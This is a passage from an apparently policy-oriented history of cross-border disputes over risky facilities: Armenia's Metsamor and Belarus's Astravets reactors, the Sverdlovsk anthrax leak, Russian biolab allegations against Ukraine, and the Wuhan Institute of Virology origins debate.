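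Armenian officials have not settled on a final date either. In August 2026 the president of Azerbaijan, whose defence ministry had threatened in 2020 to strike Metsamor, said that the plant must shut "sooner or later". Arman Yeghoyan, a member of parliament from Armenia's ruling party, replied that it could run until 2036 at the latest, "no matter what anyone says" (ARKA, *Armenian Nuclear Power Plant has a lifespan until 2036*). Four weeks later the plant's director said that work on an extension to 2041 had already begun (NEWS.am, *Director*). By the end of September Armenia was also exploring whether to run the plant until 2046 (World Nuclear News, *Armenia to make new nuclear decision 'in near future'*, 2026). In November the infrastructure minister promised only that it would run until at least 2035 (Horizon, *Armenia's nuclear power plant to remain operational until at least 2035*,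 2026).

The reactor first ran in 1980, so by 2046 it would be 66 years old. Rosatom's head, Alexey Likhachev, considers running it that long technically possible but expects it to cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The work would include another annealing of the reactor vessel, which means heating the steel to restore some of the toughness lost to neutron radiation. Engineers can repeat this treatment, but it does not reduce the earthquake risk at the site.

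Metsamor supplies up to 40 per cent of Armenia's electricity, so its closure will probably depend on a replacement. Armenia is considering designs from Russia, the United States, France, China and South Korea, and in February 2026 it finished negotiating a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Foreign governments that once supported closure or offered money for it now hope to sell Armenia its next reactor. Selling a replacement may be a more promising way to end the danger, since it would give Armenia the electricity it has always said it needed. But the companies that would build the new reactor could also profit from prolonging the old one's life, and Rosatom has offered to do both.

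### Astravets and Lithuania's objections

Unlike the others, the Astravets reactors are VVER-1200s, a recent Russian type with a full containment, and nobody classes them with the RBMKs. Lithuania's complaint was about the site, the quality of construction and how far it could trust the people in charge. A serious accident could force Lithuania to evacuate its capital, Vilnius, including the government that would have to manage the emergency.

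Events during construction and startup gave Lithuania some grounds for concern. In April 2016 workers poured too much concrete and part of a structure collapsed. That July a crew dropped the first reactor's 330-tonne vessel while moving it. Rosatom eventually agreed to replace it with one intended for another plant. A few days after the reactor began supplying electricity in November 2020, several voltage transformers exploded and the plant stopped for repairs.

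Lithuania first challenged the Astravets plant under the Espoo Convention, a United Nations treaty on cross-border environmental assessment. The treaty requires a state planning a hazardous project to study its effects on neighbours, consider reasonable alternatives and consult the countries at risk. A Ukrainian campaign group complained about the plant in 2009, and Lithuania did so in 2011. The treaty's members found in 2014 that Belarus had not met some of its obligations, and in February 2019 that it had also broken the convention in choosing the site.

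By the time Lithuania won its case, Belarus had been building the plant for more than five years. The members of the Espoo Convention can declare a breach, but they cannot stop construction. The ruling showed that Lithuania's complaint was more than rivalry between neighbours, but it did not establish that the plant was dangerous, since a government can choose a safe site by an unlawful procedure.

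After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the European Union ran stress tests on its own reactors to see how they would cope with earthquakes, floods and the loss of power or cooling. Belarus agreed to run the same tests on Astravets. In 2018 a team of European regulators gave its results a broadly favourable review and recommended improvements. The process gave outsiders more technical access than Lithuania's lawsuits had, but it also gave Belarus a partly good report to show its critics. In February 2021 the European Parliament still called for Belarus to suspend the plant's commercial launch, citing emergency shutdowns and equipment failures. The first reactor entered commercial operation four months later.

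### Refusing the power

Lithuania also tried to make the plant less profitable. In 2015 it refused to let Belarus use its Kruonis pumped-storage station as a reserve for the plant, except in emergencies. In 2017 the Lithuanian parliament voted to keep electricity from unsafe nuclear plants outside the EU off the Lithuanian market, and declared Astravets a threat to national security, public health and the environment. When the first reactor began supplying power on 3 November 2020, Lithuania's grid operator stopped trading electricity with Belarus.

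This was hard to enforce because the Baltic states still shared a synchronised grid with Russia and Belarus, and electricity flows along every available line regardless of who has contracted to buy it. Latvia went on buying power from Russia, and Lithuanian officials suspected that some of it came from Belarus. That trade ended in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In February 2025 Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia disconnected from the Russian system and joined the continental European grid, which closed the remaining physical route. They did this mainly to stop Moscow from using the shared grid against them, and would probably have done it even if Belarus had never built a reactor.

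The boycott took away export customers, but the plant's main use was to replace imported fuel at home, since Belarus's other power stations run mostly on Russian gas. Between 2020 and 2024, annual output at Astravets rose from 0.3 to 15.7 terawatt-hours, about 36 per cent of the country's electricity, while generation from other sources fell by about a quarter, from 38.4 to 28.2. Russia had lent Belarus most of the money to build the reactors, and Belarus had to repay it whether or not Lithuania bought any power. Belarus could probably have earned more with an export market, but it had already spent the money to build the first reactor by the time Lithuania stopped trading.

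Lithuania's other measures did not depend on Belarus. The health authorities bought about four million iodine tablets for people living within roughly 100 kilometres of the plant. Taken in time, a tablet fills the thyroid with ordinary iodine, so that it absorbs less of the radioactive kind. The tablets do not protect against caesium or other radioactive substances. In October 2026 Lithuania held an exercise about 30 kilometres from Astravets to practise detecting smuggled radioactive material and responding to contamination, according to Pozirk's *Lithuania holding nuclear safety drill near Belarusian border* (2026). Such preparations can reduce the harm from an accident but do not make one less likely.

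The pressure therefore led to a finding against Belarus, one outside review of the design and lost export sales, but it did not stop either reactor. The second began supplying power in May 2023. The pressure has not kept Belarus sharing information either. In September 2026 Lithuania's nuclear regulator warned Belarus again that it had not assessed the plant's possible effects on the Vilnius region. The regulator's head said Belarusian institutions were telling it nothing about any safety improvements made or planned, according to Kauno diena's *Su TATENA vadovu susitikęs Kęstutis Budrys*. In October Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, asked the head of the IAEA to help contain the risks and said he doubted the safety culture at Rosatom's plants in general.

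Belarus decided in November 2025 to build a third reactor of the same size. SB News' *Energy Ministry* reported that the country's energy minister said in October 2026 that the agreement with Rosatom was nearly ready and that the government was also considering a second plant. Lithuania can object to the third reactor much earlier than it could to the first two, but it no longer trades electricity with Belarus, so it can't threaten to stop buying the power.

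## Laboratories in the former Soviet Union, from Sverdlovsk to the war in Ukraine

Lithuania thought the reactors at Astravets were badly built and too close to Vilnius, but it did not suspect Belarus of making a weapon there. Laboratories that grow dangerous microbes are more likely to raise that suspicion, because outsiders can mistake vaccine work for weapons work. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but allows defensive research. The convention has no inspectors to check which kind of work a laboratory does.

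### The outbreak of 1979

In April and May 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg. Anthrax mainly affects grazing animals, but people can catch it by handling infected animals, eating their meat or, most dangerously, breathing in the bacterium's spores.

Officials blamed contaminated meat. They put up warning posters, burned uninspected meat at checkpoints and offered vaccination to 59,000 people, most of whom accepted. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records.

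The anthrax had come from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility at the northern end of the affected district. According to the review *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, staff had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines then ran for several hours.

Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, and the farthest known animal deaths were about 50 kilometres away. The leak therefore endangered no other country, unlike the Chernobyl explosion seven years later. Foreign governments took an interest because of what it suggested about the work at Compound 19.

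### From accident to accusation

Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace the American investigation through declassified documents. In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident, but the CIA then thought the evidence too weak to blame illegal weapons work. After more detailed reports arrived in early 1980, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They learned of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to Sverdlovsk by the Soviet defence minister.

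The CIA now judged the evidence for a weapons accident circumstantial but "compelling". Part of that evidence was that Soviet officials had hidden the nature of the disease and used almost only military forces to deal with it. The CIA was right about the source, but at least one piece of its evidence was wrong. Researchers who later interviewed residents and doctors found that civilians had run the medical response, with little or no military help.

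Relations between the two countries were already deteriorating after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In March 1980 the Soviet news agency Tass published a reply, "A Germ of Lying", that repeated the tainted-meat explanation and accused Washington of stoking the arms race. The Reagan administration later made Sverdlovsk a main part of its case that Moscow was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. It also claimed that Soviet allies were using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, which turned out to be unsubstantiated.

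A leak could show that Compound 19 held anthrax, but the Convention allows a laboratory to keep small amounts for defensive research. The American charge of a violation therefore depended on how much had escaped and what the anthrax was for, and nobody outside the Soviet Union could find out either because Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners.

The CIA had asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing opponent of biological weapons, to examine its evidence, and he doubted it. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet doctors to present their account in the United States. They described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, and 64 deaths. Meselson thought the meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. He had been misled, because the only people with access to the patients'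 records were hiding the cause.

Boris Yeltsin, who was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, later said that the head of the KGB had demanded that the production facilities be closed after the leak, but the military had moved them instead. The army set up a new plant at Stepnogorsk, an isolated city in Kazakhstan, and developed a strain of anthrax there that was three times as lethal.

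### The admission and the map

In February 1992 Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, told President George Bush privately that the outbreak had come from a weapons facility. In May a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". Yeltsin's own disarmament chief soon expressed doubt about this, and in 1998 a Russian general was still denying it and suggested that someone had spread the anthrax deliberately to discredit the institute.

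Yeltsin's government let Meselson's team visit the city in June 1992 and again in August 1993. The team reconstructed the outbreak without the confiscated hospital records (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*). They checked a list of 68 dead, which the government had drawn up to compensate families, against gravestones, pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies and interviews with relatives. They then worked out where 66 of the patients had probably been during the daytime in the first week of April, and placed 60 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19.

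Five of the patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended army reserve classes inside it, which began on Monday 2 April. Records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day but rarely during the rest of the month. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages further along the same line. If bad meat had caused the illness, the cases would not have matched the wind on one day.

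The study also estimated how much anthrax escaped. At a pipe workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind, about 2 per cent of the workers died. The researchers assumed that 8,000 inhaled spores would kill half the people exposed, an American military estimate, and used a large experiment on monkeys to work out how quickly the death rate falls at lower doses. On these assumptions, a death rate of 2 per cent corresponds to about nine spores per person. Using a model of how a plume spreads in the wind, they then calculated a total release of about four billion spores, which weigh a few milligrams. When they assumed that spores kill less easily, the total was 150 times larger, but still under a gram.

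This left open the possibility that Compound 19 had been doing permitted defensive research. William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons programme, said that he and other experts "hooted" at the estimate, and American analysts thought the release must have involved pounds of anthrax. The map had shown where the spores came from, but the evidence of intent came from insiders. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet programme who had moved to the United States, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale, and Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the Convention.

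The American accusation was therefore right, and if anything it understated the size of the Soviet programme. But the dispute was about the treaty and hardly touched on the laboratory's safety. Once Washington took the accident as proof of a weapons programme, it had little reason to offer safety advice, and Moscow could not have accepted any without revealing what the laboratory was for.

### Paying for safer laboratories

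The break-up of the Soviet Union left weapons sites and germ collections in several new countries. It also left thousands of specialists with shrinking incomes, and Western governments feared that some would sell their knowledge abroad. The United States began its Cooperative Threat Reduction programme in 1991 to secure Soviet weapons and the places that made and stored them. The programme dealt mainly with nuclear weapons at first and later expanded to chemical and biological ones.

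*The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes two science centres that worked towards the same goal. The European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States set up one in Moscow in 1994, and another opened in Kyiv. The centres paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, trained them and put them in touch with foreign colleagues.

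Outsiders gained access most easily in countries that had inherited a Soviet site without the military organisation that ran it. Kazakhstan let American scientists and officials visit Stepnogorsk in 1995, and they learned that the plant could have produced an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. The United States later paid to dismantle the plant. Kazakhstan gave up nothing it wanted, because it had no plans to use the plant.

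In Russia, visits had to be reciprocal. In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to open biological sites to one another, starting with non-military ones. American and British teams visited several Russian civilian institutes, and Russian teams visited sites in the West. But the three governments never agreed on terms for visiting military laboratories, so Compound 19 and the other army laboratories stayed closed, and the process lapsed in the mid-1990s. In August 2010 Russia announced that it was also leaving the Moscow science centre, which moved to Kazakhstan in 2014. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter from George Mason University, reports that Russia is now building a laboratory of the highest biosafety level at a military site that has worked with Ebola, Marburg and smallpox.

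In the 2000s the American programme focused more on ordinary public health and veterinary laboratories, some of which still kept dangerous Soviet-era cultures. In August 2005 the US Department of Defense and Ukraine's health ministry signed an agreement to stop the spread of pathogens and expertise that could help someone make biological weapons. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, lists the costs of four of the resulting laboratories in its *BIOLAB Slides* (2026): $3.5 million for a reference laboratory at a plague research institute, $2.1 million for a veterinary institute, and $1.9 million and $1.7 million for diagnostic laboratories in Zakarpattia and Kherson. The money paid for design, construction, equipment and furniture.

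These were small sums, comparable with the grants for fire doors and training at Soviet-designed reactors. But a fire door at a power station has no military use, whereas a well-equipped laboratory with trained staff could support either defensive or offensive work. The money also came from the American defence ministry, under an agreement whose title mentioned biological weapons. Someone who distrusted the United States could read the paperwork as describing a weapons programme, though the aim was to prevent one. Russian officials may have found this easy to believe, since the Soviet Union had hidden much of its own weapons programme inside a nominally civilian organisation.

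### Georgia and the first charges against Ukraine

Zanders thinks Russia's campaign against the American programme probably began in Georgia in early 2008, a few months before Russia and Georgia went to war. It intensified after a reference laboratory, later named after the American senator Richard Lugar, opened near Tbilisi in 2011. In 2012 the head of Russia's consumer health agency accused Georgia of using swine fever to sabotage Russia.

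Georgia responded by hosting foreign experts at the Lugar laboratory, and in 2018 it reported on their visit, jointly with Germany, to the members of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Russian accusations continued. A visit can reassure governments that are unsure, but it cannot satisfy a critic who does not want to be convinced. Zanders says Russia's motives are uncertain and suggests that they partly reflect Vladimir Putin's ambition to regain control over former Soviet territory, at a time when several of these countries were moving closer to the European Union and NATO.

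Similar charges against Ukraine followed. An article published online in October 2013 attacked the construction of a biosafety level 3 laboratory near Kharkiv and claimed that the Pentagon was using a worldwide network of such laboratories to collect other countries' germs for American weapons. Later articles presented the laboratories as a ring around Russia. Some reproduced documents that Zanders suggests may have come from a plague research station in Crimea, which had received European safety aid before Russia annexed the peninsula in 2014.

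### The invasion and the order to destroy samples

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 6 March its defence ministry said it had found evidence of an "emergency clean-up" to remove traces of a military biological programme financed by the Pentagon.

Ukrainian laboratories had indeed been destroying samples. The World Health Organization told Reuters that it had "strongly recommended" that Ukraine destroy high-threat pathogens to prevent potential spills (*WHO advised Ukraine to destroy pathogens in labs to prevent 'potential spills'*). Biosecurity experts said that troop movements and the bombardment of cities had made a leak more likely, and Zanders adds that untrained soldiers might mishandle the cultures.

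Outsiders can't easily tell whether a laboratory is destroying samples for safety or to hide evidence. The Soviet authorities were hiding something when they seized medical records in 1979. Ukraine's laboratory staff destroyed samples on safety advice that the World Health Organization publicly confirmed, but this left fewer samples that could have disproved Russia's charge.

Russia supported its case with a dossier that eventually exceeded 300 pages. It included documents that Russia described as classified and said it had captured in Ukrainian laboratories, but many of them had been on public websites for years, including the American embassy's site in Kyiv. Congress had discussed the funding in open hearings, and Ukraine had described its work on infectious diseases to the Convention's members in 2004.

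Russian troops also had better access than Meselson had at Compound 19. They took over several biological research facilities, and from March to November 2022 they occupied the city of Kherson, where the United States had helped pay for a laboratory. Destroyed samples could explain why they found no weapons cultures, but a production programme would also have needed large vessels and machinery, which staff could not have removed in a few days. The dossier relied on contracts, project descriptions and lists of germs rather than on any such equipment.

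On 13 May Russia's ambassador told the Security Council that the laboratories had posed a real threat to Russia, and used this to justify the invasion. Yet Moscow does not seem to have consulted Ukraine about the laboratories after the invasion began, and it sent the United States formal questions only in June. The attack also made a leak more likely. A government that mainly feared a leak would have had strong reasons to keep the fighting away from the laboratories, so the charge is better evidence of how Russia defended the war than of why it started it. NATO and the G7 also feared that Russia might use such charges as a pretext for its own use of chemical or biological weapons.

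### The consultative meeting and the Security Council

The American government received Russia's questions on 13 June, with a request for a reply within ten days. It replied that the attached documents were almost unreadable and asked for legible copies. Russia refused, and on 29 June it asked for a formal consultative meeting, the procedure the Convention's members had developed for disputes about compliance. They had held only one such meeting before, in 1997, over Cuba's accusation that the United States had spread a crop pest from an aircraft, and it reached no conclusion.

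Jozef Goldblat, an expert on disarmament law, had predicted the problem in 1972. He thought consultation was unnecessary between friendly states and would not work between states at war. Any conclusion needs the agreement of everyone present, including the accuser and the accused.

The second meeting took place in Geneva in September 2022. Lentzos writes in *Biological weapon allegations* that Russia relied on four points: an American patent that it said could have military uses, germ collections that it thought had little to do with Ukraine's common diseases, a Turkish drone that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, and the Pentagon's funding. Each could raise a question, but together they did not show that anyone had made or planned a weapon.

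Ninety states attended, fewer than half of those entitled to. Lentzos sorted them by what they said or published:

| Position on the Russian charges | States |
|---|---|
| Accused the United States and Ukraine of a breach | 1 (Russia) |
| Said questions remained, without alleging a breach | 8, including China |
| Rejected the charges | 42 |
| Supported the Convention without taking sides | 12 |
| Published no view | 25 |
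| The accused | 2 |

The meeting's official report, BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *FCM final report* (2022), records only that there was no consensus on the outcome.

In October Russia became the first state to use the Convention's other procedure, a complaint to the Security Council. It proposed that a commission of the Council's fifteen members investigate and report by 30 November. The draft did not explain how the commission would gather evidence, and Mexico called the timetable unrealistic. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained. Many of them abstained for reasons other than doubts about the evidence. Heimerback (2022), in *SC*, said that Norway did not want to damage the procedure for future complaints made in good faith.

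UN disarmament officials told the Council in March, May and October that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. In October they added that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. An inspection that found no programme would have been stronger evidence, but nobody had the power to carry one out. For this reason, several of the states that declined to take sides in Geneva wanted a proper verification system. Negotiators had been working on one until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. That decision later left the American government with no independent inspectors to clear it.

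### The charges in 2026

On 12 June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced evidence of American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, and accused powerful people of covering it up. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026) raised concerns about dangerous research, poor oversight and the risk of Russia attacking or seizing a laboratory in Ukraine, but did not claim that the laboratories made weapons. Pandora Report objected that none of the slides came from a finished intelligence assessment, and that two came directly from a Russian disinformation briefing.

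Within a week Russia's defence ministry was citing the release as further proof that Ukraine had broken the Convention, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The American complaint was about safety and secrecy, but the ministry used it to support a charge of weapons work. Ukraine's health ministry responded by citing the international consultations of 2022. According to Sputnik Arabic's *روسيا* (2026), a Russian foreign ministry official repeated the claim in October that the Pentagon had supported the development of biological weapon components in Ukraine, and said Moscow was waiting for a reply from Washington.

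## The Wuhan Institute of Virology

Russia had accused laboratories funded by a rival, but the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in central China, came under suspicion from countries that had helped it. France had helped build its most secure laboratory, and the United States had paid for some of its research on bat viruses. In December 2019 a new coronavirus, SARS-CoV-2, began spreading in the same city, and American officials soon asked whether it had escaped from the institute. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic that followed killed at least 20 million people. Nobody has established whether a laboratory accident started the pandemic, but if one did, it was by far the deadliest accident in the history of technology.

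### The French agreement

China had been asking for a biosafety level 4 laboratory since the 1990s, and the SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003 strengthened its case. SARS, another coronavirus disease, infected 8,098 people, most of them in China, and killed 774. In October 2004 the French and Chinese presidents, Jacques Chirac and Hu Jintao, signed an agreement under which France would supply parts and know-how for a level 4 laboratory at the Wuhan institute. China promised to strengthen its laws on dangerous pathogens, using French rules as a model, and to keep an inventory of virus strains that would be open to inspection.

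Laske and Massey report in *The strange saga of how France helped build Wuhan's top-security virus lab* that French defence and intelligence officials opposed the deal. They feared that the Chinese army would use the technology, and others doubted that China would run the laboratory safely. A senior civil servant recalled that most of the experts consulted had thought France would be unable to monitor anything there. Another asked what France would do if China broke the terms, and was told that it had no response to offer.

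Alain Mérieux, a billionaire from a family of vaccine and diagnostics makers, led the French side from 2008 and wanted the laboratory built faster, but even he warned the government of "a serious biological accident". He blamed the risk on French incompetence, including poorly planned training and an unfinished review of China's safety documents.

Builders finished the laboratory in January 2015, after 11 years and at a cost of $44 million. Only Chinese regulators certified it. When the French prime minister opened it in February 2017, he announced €1 million over five years for joint work that was due to involve about 50 French scientists. None of them took up a post there. The joint committee that was supposed to plan and review the research had held its last meeting in June 2016.

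Some cooperation did take place. Nine Chinese researchers each trained for three weeks in the French level 4 laboratory in Lyon. According to China Daily, a state newspaper, the expert René Courcol worked on quality control at Wuhan from 2017 under the French agreement. The Institut Pasteur's *Four-year research group to be set up in China* (2017) describes a small team in Shanghai, with €150,000 a year, whose work was to be connected with the Wuhan laboratory.

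China may not have been solely responsible for the rest falling through. The head of the French medical research agency refused to approve new technical support because France could no longer monitor the laboratory, and French officials turned down repeated Chinese requests for virus strains. One former health minister wondered whether China had shut France out or France had lost interest.

France had made the same mistake as the donors who paid out their reactor grants early. Once China had the building, France had little left to withhold that China wanted except the virus strains. France could have offered these in return for access, but sending deadly viruses to a laboratory it could not inspect would have increased the danger it feared.

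### American money and the 2018 cables

American funding for the institute paid for research rather than safety. GAO's *Federal Research* (2023) reports that the institute received $1,413,720 between 2014 and 2021. About $600,000 came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and the rest from the US foreign aid agency. All of it passed through EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that studied how animal viruses infect people. The researchers tested samples from bats and, under the NIH grant, combined natural bat coronaviruses with the viruses that cause SARS and the related disease MERS to learn which might infect humans.

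In October 2014, a few months after the NIH grant began, the American government paused funding for gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make certain viruses deadlier or more contagious. The NIH decided that the pause did not cover this project, but it required EcoHealth to stop the work and report at once if any hybrid virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent strain.

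The condition turned out to be hard to check. The US health department's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) records that EcoHealth filed its report on the grant's fifth year in August 2021, nearly two years late. NIH reviewers thought one experiment in it might have exceeded the limit. EcoHealth replied that it had already reported the same experiment in 2018. The NIH asked for the laboratory notebooks, but only the institute had them, and it never sent them. EcoHealth's contract with the institute lacked the required clause on access to records. The bat virus in that experiment is not closely related to SARS-CoV-2, so the experiment could not have produced it. But the episode showed that the NIH had imposed a safety rule it could not enforce.

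U.S. embassy staff met the institute's scientists and reported to Washington on its new laboratory on 19 January 2018. The U.S. Embassy in Beijing's *China Opens First Bio Safety Level 4 Laboratory* (2018) describes "a serious shortage of appropriately trained technicians and investigators". Staff from a level 4 laboratory in Galveston, Texas, were reportedly helping with training, and the institute would have welcomed more help from the United States and international organisations. The State Department at first blacked out a sentence saying that China would probably need more outside technical assistance, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Wuhan lab denied BSL4 access for SARS work without clear reasoning*.

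The cable became famous as a warning, but its summary also said that the staff shortage and unclear Chinese rules were limiting the laboratory's productivity. The cable was about the level 4 laboratory, and the institute studied many of its bat coronaviruses elsewhere. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, reports that the institute's safety committee allowed work on these viruses at level 2 unless it involved animals. Shi Zhengli, who led the coronavirus research, had asked to study the SARS virus itself in the level 4 laboratory, but the Chinese authorities refused without giving a reason.

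Rogin (2020) reports in *State Department cables warned of safety issues at Wuhan lab* that this cable and a later one recommended giving the institute more support. Western engineers had given the same advice about Soviet-designed reactors, but the institute received no extra American help.

### Funding stops and accusations begin

Rogin's column appeared in the Washington Post on 14 April 2020. Five days later the NIH told EcoHealth to stop paying the institute while the agency reviewed allegations that the virus had come from there, and on 24 April it cancelled the whole grant. In July it reinstated the grant but suspended all work under it. It also told EcoHealth to arrange for an outside team to inspect the institute and find out whether its staff had possessed the virus before December 2019.

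EcoHealth had no authority over a Chinese state institute. It could offer to resume payments, but these had averaged about $120,000 a year, which would probably not have bought an inspection even before the pandemic. By July the American government had also publicly accused the institute, so letting inspectors in would have looked to China like submitting to an investigation. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, claimed there was "enormous" evidence that the virus came from the laboratory, according to NDTV's *US Releases Internal Cable From 2018 On Concerns Over Wuhan Virus Lab* (2020). Rogin had written in April that the intelligence agencies had supplied no evidence to confirm the suspicion.

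WHO had more standing to ask. International and Chinese experts carried out a joint study in Wuhan from 14 January to 10 February 2021 (WHO, *Press briefing by the international team*, 2021). In their report they called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely", according to National Geographic. They had not inspected the laboratories for safety, and relied on the staff's verbal assurances that they followed the correct procedures. In August WHO (2021) asked all governments to provide the data and access needed for further studies. The following year its new advisory group on the origins of pathogens recommended further investigation of a possible laboratory accident. Health Policy Watch called this the first such formal step by experts working for WHO.

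China did not agree. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), the advisory group's second report, lists what China withheld: staff health records, safety audits, records of the laboratories' work, and 508 virus sequences from patients in early 2020. It was 2023 before Chinese scientists released genetic data from samples taken at Wuhan's Huanan market in January 2020. The Chinese government says that its part of the work is finished and that WHO should examine laboratories in other countries.

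China was not the only government to hold back evidence. WHO also asked the United States for the data behind its intelligence assessments and did not get them. The German government replied that it was still preparing its report.

### What the evidence supports

The evidence for an animal origin begins with the Huanan market, which sold live wild animals. Many of the December 2019 patients with no known link to the market lived near it. Samples from the market contained genetic traces of several species that could have carried the virus. They also contained two early lineages of the virus, which suggests that it passed into people more than once. None of 43,850 blood samples taken in Wuhan before December 2019 tested positive, so the virus had probably not been spreading widely for long. Earlier coronaviruses also reached people through animals, SARS through civets and MERS through camels.

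But nobody has found an infected animal at the market or on the farms that supplied it. The closest known bat viruses, from China and Laos, are too different genetically to be the direct source. An infected person could also have brought the virus to the market, where crowding helped it spread.

The evidence for a laboratory origin is mostly circumstantial. The institute collected and altered SARS-like viruses in the city where the pandemic began, handled some of them at low biosafety levels and would not open its records. Silver (2026), in *A New Piece of the Puzzle of Covid's Origin*, adds that Wuhan's system for disposing of biohazardous waste failed repeatedly in the months before the outbreak. Yet no public evidence places SARS-CoV-2 or its immediate ancestor in any laboratory before the outbreak. Shi said she had searched her own records and found no match. Some proponents point to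 the virus's furin cleavage site, which helps it enter human cells, but similar sites occur in other coronaviruses in nature.

American intelligence agencies have disagreed about the origin of the Covid-19 virus since 2021. In that year, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments, favoured an animal origin with low confidence, meaning that their information was thin or hard to corroborate. One agency favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence, and three could not decide. By 2023 both the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory accident, for different reasons. The CIA joined them in January 2025, with low confidence. All the agencies agreed that the virus was not developed as a weapon, unlike the anthrax released at Sverdlovsk, and nearly all agreed that it was not genetically engineered.

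In June 2025 the WHO advisory group concluded that an animal origin had the most support in the available evidence. It could neither confirm nor exclude a laboratory accident because it lacked the necessary records. Twenty-three of its 27 original members repeated the main conclusion in *COVID's origins*, published in Nature. The group was not unanimous, and one member resigned two weeks before publication. Three others, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked not to be listed as authors. Inter Press Service (2025) reported that many had criticized the report for offering nothing new.

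China's secrecy is weak evidence for a laboratory origin. The Soviet government seized medical records at Sverdlovsk to hide a real leak, but a government that didn't know what an inquiry would find might also refuse one. In 2021, American intelligence analysts attributed China's secrecy to such uncertainty and to resentment at political pressure. They also judged that Chinese officials had not known of the virus before it emerged.

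The pandemic's origin was still unresolved in late 2026. The release of Anthony Fauci's pandemic diaries that July revived the argument (Carlson 2026, *Animal spillover?*). Fauci had headed the NIH institute that funded EcoHealth's grant. When WHO published the 2025 report, its director-general said that all hypotheses must remain on the table (WHO 2025), and China has not supplied the records that might settle the question.

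### Limits on research abroad, and lawsuits

The United States kept cutting its ties with the institute. The NIH ended EcoHealth's agreement with the institute in August 2022 because the notebooks had never arrived. In September 2023 the health department barred the institute from federal funding for ten years. The usual ban is three years, and the Washington Examiner's *HHS pulls all federal funding from Wuhan Institute of Virology* reports that officials lengthened this one partly because their emails to the institute had bounced. In January 2025 the department barred EcoHealth as well.

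Since January 2024, the NIH has also required all its American grant holders to make sure that foreign partners give them access to laboratory notebooks and data at least once a year. This requirement would have filled the gap in the EcoHealth contract, and laboratories that comply can still receive funding.

On 5 May 2025 President Donald Trump went further, ordering agencies to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries whose oversight did not meet American standards. Countries in the second group could in theory regain funding by improving their oversight, but the order offered no help to do so.

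Cutting off American funding can keep taxpayers from paying for a dangerous experiment, but it does not stop a foreign government from paying for one. In 2025, when the United States no longer had a grant to withdraw, scientists at the Wuhan institute described a new bat coronavirus that can use the same human receptor as SARS-CoV-2. They had grown it in a level 2 laboratory with extra precautions, which their own safety committee had approved. The WHO advisory group recommended that countries treat such viruses as higher-risk.

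Lawsuits have not done better. Missouri sued China, its ruling party and the institute in April 2020. American law generally protects foreign states from such suits, and an appeals court allowed only the claim that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment. China did not appear in court, and in March 2025 a judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion by default. The judge did not rule on where the virus came from. In late 2025 Missouri disclosed that Wuhan's city government, the institute and its parent academy had sued the state in a Chinese court for about $50 billion over damage to their reputations.

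### The SARS escapes of 2003 and 2004

Some laboratory accidents have caused less conflict. Within a year of the end of the SARS epidemic in July 2003, the virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. In Singapore, a doctoral student caught it in September 2003 while working with West Nile virus samples contaminated with SARS. The government invited an international panel, which found poor safety practices and recommended changes. In Taiwan, a scientist at a military research institute caught the virus in December while cleaning up spilled waste in a biosafety level 4 laboratory, then flew to Singapore for a conference before falling ill. Singapore quarantined the people he had met. Neither man infected anyone else.

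The Beijing escape was worse. In spring 2004, researchers at a national virology institute caught SARS, probably because colleagues had moved virus they wrongly believed was dead into an ordinary laboratory. Nine people fell ill and one, the mother of a researcher, died. China closed the institute, worked with WHO to investigate, and punished several senior officials.

No government imposed sanctions or cut off scientific ties over any of these accidents. France signed its agreement on the Wuhan laboratory about six months after the Beijing escape. The French had reason to see the escape as an argument for building a better laboratory.

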